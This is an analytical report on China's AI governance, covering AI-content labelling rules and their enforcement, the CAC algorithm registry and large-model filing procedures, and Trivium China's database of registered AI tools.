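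Platforms sort the files they receive into three groups: those whose metadata confirms that AI made them, those whose users declare it, and those that only show signs of it. OCPL describes active detection as a duty, but Yu wrote that the system does not require it, because many platforms lack the technical ability. For the same reason, the CAC chose metadata over digital watermarks, which are embedded in the image or sound itself and are harder to remove. This choice kept costs down for small companies, but ordinary editing or a change of file format can erase the metadata label.

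Users can also ask for a file without a visible label. The provider may supply one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The file must still carry the hidden label.

Trivium said a regulation and its matching standard rarely come out together, as these did, and read this as a sign of closer coordination between policymakers and technical experts. That reading fits Yu's account, in which large platforms took part in pilot tests and specialists in law, technology and standards helped with the drafting.

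### Compliance since September 2025

Four months after the measures took effect, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million, according to Yu. In an official survey taken after one month, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels were useful as a warning. These numbers show that large companies built the labelling functions, but they don't measure the share of synthetic content in circulation that has a label, the figure that matters for trust.

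In independent checks, however, a ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on the social platform Rednote (also known as Xiaohongshu) in February 2026. OCPL's reviewer still found them there in early June, and also found them on WeChat's video channels. Platforms also wrongly flagged people's own writing as AI-generated, and some digital artists began to livestream their work to prove that they had made it. Images that mix real and synthetic parts are especially hard to detect. Commercial detectors caught 91% of fully synthetic images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered.

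Companies also have commercial reasons to leave labels off. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina, called Jimeng in China, put visible watermarks on free users' work and charged for unmarked output. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, left watermarks off by default, and people in China could reach it through a VPN.

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against ByteDance's Dreamina, its video editor CapCut and its companion app Catbox for failing to label AI content effectively. It cited the Cybersecurity Law and the newer rules on generative AI and labelling. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026)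 noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, so publicity was the only part of the punishment that outsiders could see. Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) gave the companion app's name as Cici.

Most of the other enforcement came through campaigns. One that began in April 2026 removed more than 6 million items in its first stage. By 2 September the second stage had removed another 5.61 million and penalised 49,000 accounts, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). The second stage targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so it is hard to tell from the totals how much of the enforcement concerned labelling. In July the CAC reported that platforms had corrected or added labels 1.275 million times in about two months during a separate drive on short videos, but its published examples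 were staged dramas with human actors, such as people posing as struggling delivery riders.

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that, as a result of the campaign, major platforms had expanded the databases they use to spot cloned voices, and app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps already on sale. OCPL found no binding standard for the share of AI-generated content that platforms must detect, and the official guidance on detection is voluntary and vague.

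## The algorithm registry as an enforcement tool and a source of data

The CAC opened the algorithm registry on 1 March 2022, the day the recommendation rules took effect. Trivium China's *CAC launches algorithm registration system* (2022) came out the same day and again called the rules "likely the strictest of their kind globally". Officials use the registry to track influential algorithms and the companies that run them. The CAC publishes part of each filing, so outsiders have also used the registry to study China's AI industry, and Trivium built its own database from it.

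### Filing step by step

Under Article 24, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, a company whose service meets the public opinion test must file within 10 working days of launch. It must report any later change within 10 working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days if it closes the service. Once the company submits complete documents, the national or provincial CAC has 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If documents are missing, officials refuse the filing and explain why. Article 25 gives no other ground for refusal, so officials can't use it to reject an algorithm as harmful. Pandaily's *Chinese Cyberspace Watchdog Releases Filing List of Information Service Algorithms* noted that a filing does not amount to recognition by the regulator.

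The CAC's user manual for the system, from February 2022, contains screenshots of most of the forms. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* went through them in order:

1. **Company.** The company enters its name, registration number, address, licence and number of monthly active users.
2. **Product.** It states how people reach the product, who uses it, whether they need to register under their real names and whether the product has government approval. It describes each function in fewer than 500 characters.
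3. **Algorithm basics.** It gives the algorithm's type, name, version and launch date. It then uploads a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish, each up to 20 MB.
4. **Algorithm details.** It describes the algorithm in up to 200 characters, picks the use from a menu and answers whether the input includes biometric or identity data. It can also name the datasets it used for training. Two further sections cover the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks.

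The manual has no screenshots of those last two sections and doesn't specify what the self-assessment must contain. The self-assessment could be a few pages of assurances or a detailed technical report. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, thought the self-assessment might deal with control of public expression, since some registered algorithms exist to find and remove illegal content.

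Sheehan and Du also treated the list of training datasets as required. Pekingnology read the same manual and found that companies could leave that part blank. This matters because the datasets are among the few technical facts in the filing that an outsider could not guess.

A later guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for an algorithm filing: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company manages algorithm security, the self-assessment and the text for publication. Officials must approve the company's own details before it can file an algorithm.

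The legal status of algorithm filings is still unsettled. Liu Tianlong, a law student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, wrote in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) that disputes over how administrative law should classify a filing have hindered the system, and that its scope and disclosure rules are unclear.

### Douyin's public entry

The company writes the public description itself as part of the filing. Douyin's entry, which Pekingnology translated, begins with the data its recommendation algorithm uses: device information, the user's location, and behaviour such as clicks, searches, follows, downloads and purchases. A deep learning model estimates how likely the user is to interact with each video. The system then sorts the candidate videos, spreads out similar ones and sends the result to the user's feed. The user's next actions feed back into the model.

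The entry also describes an "interest exploration" mechanism to counter information cocoons. Each round of recommendations includes some categories the user has rarely watched, plus a random item.

This is a fair outline of how a modern video feed works, but it has no numbers, so a user can't learn from it how much a finished video counts compared with a "like", or what share of the content is unfamiliar. Weibo's entry for its trending searches looks more precise because it gives a formula, which adds search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du pointed out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula.

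The filing number is more useful to officials than the description. Companies must display it prominently in their apps or on their websites, with a link to the published entry. Each algorithm gets its own number. On a public notice by the video site Youku, the numbers for the search and recommendation algorithms differ in only two digits. An inspector who finds a problem with one algorithm can identify it exactly and order the company to correct it without acting against the whole app.

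### The first 30 algorithms

On 12 August 2022 the CAC published its first list, with 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Kuaishou. The list contained no code, and the filing duty never covered every algorithm. Schaefer had a point about how unusual the list was, but she overstated its contents when she told McGregor that she knew of no other country with a "public facing list of every piece of code" that manages people's online decisions.

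She was more careful about what companies had given officials in private, and called the CAC's eventual access to the code "a big question mark". Bloomberg warned, in a story in the Taipei Times, that the disclosures might compromise corporate secrets. In the same story Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law, said companies had certainly filed much more detail than the CAC published, including some business secrets. But he said the CAC requires only basic information, and might ask for more when it investigates a suspected data violation.

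In *Don’t Assume China’s AI Regulations Are Just a Power Play*, Musser rejected the idea that the registry was a pretext for collecting trade secrets. Many of the key fields are optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters, which is hardly enough to reveal how a valuable algorithm works. He argued that the government could already demand the code under the 2015 National Security Law if it wanted it.

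The manual mostly supports Musser on code and Zhai on the amount of unpublished material. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the filing gives officials direct access to an algorithm or its code, and wrote that further reporting supported this. But the character limits don't apply to the self-assessment, and a 20 MB file can hold a lot of technical detail. The Internet Governance Project similarly wrote that the published descriptions were much like what Facebook and YouTube already disclose, but that the CAC holds more data and can intervene.

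A filing also can't show whether the software works as the company described. To check that, officials have to inspect companies under Article 28, and the CAC soon began to do so. In March 2022 it announced a campaign on platform algorithms lasting until the end of the year, according to Trivium China's *Algorthim regulation a go-go* (2022). The campaign started on 8 April and combined self-evaluation by companies with on-site inspections, according to ISD's *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*.

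Inspectors still have to understand the algorithms they examine. Sheehan and Du cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". They also compared the registry with model cards, short documents in which developers describe an AI model's uses, limits and performance, often with separate results for different groups of people. These let outside readers judge whether a model is biased. In the Chinese system, the public gets a separate, less detailed document, and the government decides what counts as a risk.

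### How registration spread to generative AI

In January 2023, the deep synthesis rules extended the filing duty to companies that generate or alter media and to the technical supporters that supply them. One model can therefore appear in the registry more than once. Baidu filed ERNIE once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to businesses.

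In July 2023 the CAC and other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which cover chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public. Article 17 requires services that meet the public opinion test to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms under the recommendation rules. On paper, this only extended the existing procedure to a third group of providers.

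In practice the CAC added a much stricter procedure beside the old one. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual registration system", according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor who between April and June 2024 interviewed lawyers with direct experience of the process. Companies usually begin with the ordinary algorithm filing, which the lawyers considered relatively easy and largely a formality. For generative AI products open to the public, officials then require a "large-model filing", in which they test the product themselves. The Guangzhou guide adds a simplified version, called registration, for services that run on a model another company has already filed.

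| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing | Large-model registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms | Generative AI services for the public | Public services that call an already filed model |
| Main documents | Self-assessment and text for publication | Security assessment, blocked keywords, test questions | Much the same, without the security assessment |
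| Official testing | Not part of the filing | Yes, through test accounts | Yes, through test accounts |
| Published in | The registry's own lists | Separate CAC announcements | Separate CAC announcements |

Approval by the local and then the central CAC is part of the procedure for large models. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company gets the form from its provincial CAC office, assesses its own model and submits the results with test accounts. Some accounts omit the company's extra content filters, so officials can see what the model produces when its training is the only safeguard. If the provincial office is not satisfied, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and tries again. If it is satisfied, it passes the case to the central CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology again before issuing a number.

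The 31 categories of risk are also part of the large-model filing. They come from TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard for generative AI services, and range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. A company that files a shopping app's recommendation algorithm does not have to test it against this list.

Researchers have disagreed about whether China licenses generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's interviews and the Guangzhou guide support Sheehan's account for large-model filings, since officials can keep a product offline until its answers satisfy them.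 Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm filing better.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is hard to tell how often officials hold products back. It had accepted 190 models by August 2024. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and apply again, but some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The lawyers expected officials to concentrate on politically sensitive and other banned content. One of them said the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models.

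### Trivium's database

The published lists are hard to use because they are in Chinese and spread over many documents. In 2025 Schaefer combined the deep synthesis and generative AI records in one spreadsheet, added machine translations and made it free to download. She described the results in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, named after the Chinese start-up whose model had surprised foreign observers that January. In a WIRED article, Liu described the registry as a guide to China's AI industry that the CAC had made inadvertently.

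Schaefer counted 3,739 registered tools as of April 2025, with about 250 to 300 added each month. Of these, 3,234 came from the deep synthesis lists and 505 from the large-model procedure, so about 86% of the tools needed only the easier filing. The database includes simple product-picture generators and customer service voices as well as large language models, but it excludes recommendation algorithms.

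She then added information that the CAC does not supply. She ran batches of queries against Chinese state databases to find links to the state. She also had DeepSeek assign each tool to a single industry category and checked a sample of 500. She called the findings preliminary and expected small errors.

| Finding, April 2025 | Number | Share | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu | 2,978 | 80% | Shows where companies registered |
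| Links to the state | 834 | 22% | Includes small minority stakes held by state funds |
| Foreign multinationals | 19 | 0.5% | May miss joint ventures |
| General-purpose or multimedia tools | 2,053 | 55% | One category per tool, chosen by an AI model |

Thirteen foreign companies held the 19 records, and Canva, the Australian design company, had five of them. Canva was the only one to offer its technology to other businesses. The rest used generative AI to support what they already sold, as with IKEA's shopping assistant and GE Healthcare's tool for answering questions about equipment manuals.

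The state-linked share needs more careful interpretation because it includes both national laboratories with ambitious models of their own and state companies that rely heavily on private partners. The oil company PetroChina, for example, developed its model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. Schaefer considered the three state telecoms companies the most innovative of the large state enterprises. She attributed 75 tools to them in total, although her separate figures of 41, 38 and six add up to 85.

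More than half of the tools did general jobs, such as writing text or making images, and Schaefer concluded that Chinese companies were still competing over basic technology instead of building applications on each other's models. Among specific industries, education had the most tools (222), followed by health (203). Another 971 records in the database had "large model" in their names, but she suspected most were lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

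To find the more serious developers, she looked for companies that let other businesses build on their tools, which left 1,104 tools from about 650 companies. This filter is a sensible first step but a rough one, because a company can also sell access to a product that runs on someone else's model.

Schaefer concluded more broadly that DeepSeek was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly". The database shows a crowded field with new entrants every month, but it can't show that such a field was bound to produce a model as good as DeepSeek's, especially if hundreds of the entrants were adapting the same few models.

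### What registration counts cannot show

Schaefer warned against using the number of filings to measure innovation. Alibaba had 66 filings and DeepSeek had three, mainly because Alibaba has far more subsidiaries and apps. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, using a dataset built partly on Trivium's work, and found further limits to what the filings can show.

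New versions of a model rarely appear in the records. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry, so a company can improve its main model several times in a year without changing its number of entries. The records also omit military research, services abroad and tools that companies use only internally. The dates are also late, because a filing typically takes two to five months.

Local subsidies distort the numbers in the other direction. Dozens of cities pay companies 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A company may therefore file a minor model for the money, or register it in the city that pays best. The five leading provinces can also afford the largest rewards, so their share of filings, still above 80% in Qian's data, reflects subsidies as well as talent.

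Schaefer expected filings for basic models to slow as a few winners emerged, and filings for specific industries to surge. Qian's data fit the first half of this forecast, since new filings from the leading developers slowed in 2025. But those developers were also releasing new versions that the registry doesn't record, so the slowdown is a poor measure of how much work they were doing on their models.

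### A reusable tool

Sheehan has argued that China regulates AI through narrow rules for one technology after another, and that regulators can reuse the registry each time. In 2022 he and Du called it scaffolding because officials can learn even from thin filings which algorithms exist and where they need to ask for more information. They compared this with China's early attempts to control the internet, which many people thought futile until the government had learned enough to tighten control. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan described the registry as a tool that had become a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

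Trivium's figures support the claim about reuse. By April 2025, companies had made more than 3,200 deep synthesis filings through a system that the CAC had designed for recommendation algorithms. The 505 generative AI records support the step-by-step part of the argument, but they also show the limits of reuse. When the CAC wanted real control over what chatbots produce, it kept the legal wording of the old filing duty but built a new procedure with tests and two levels of review. The number of successful registrations doesn't show whether officials learn much from the thousands of ordinary filings.
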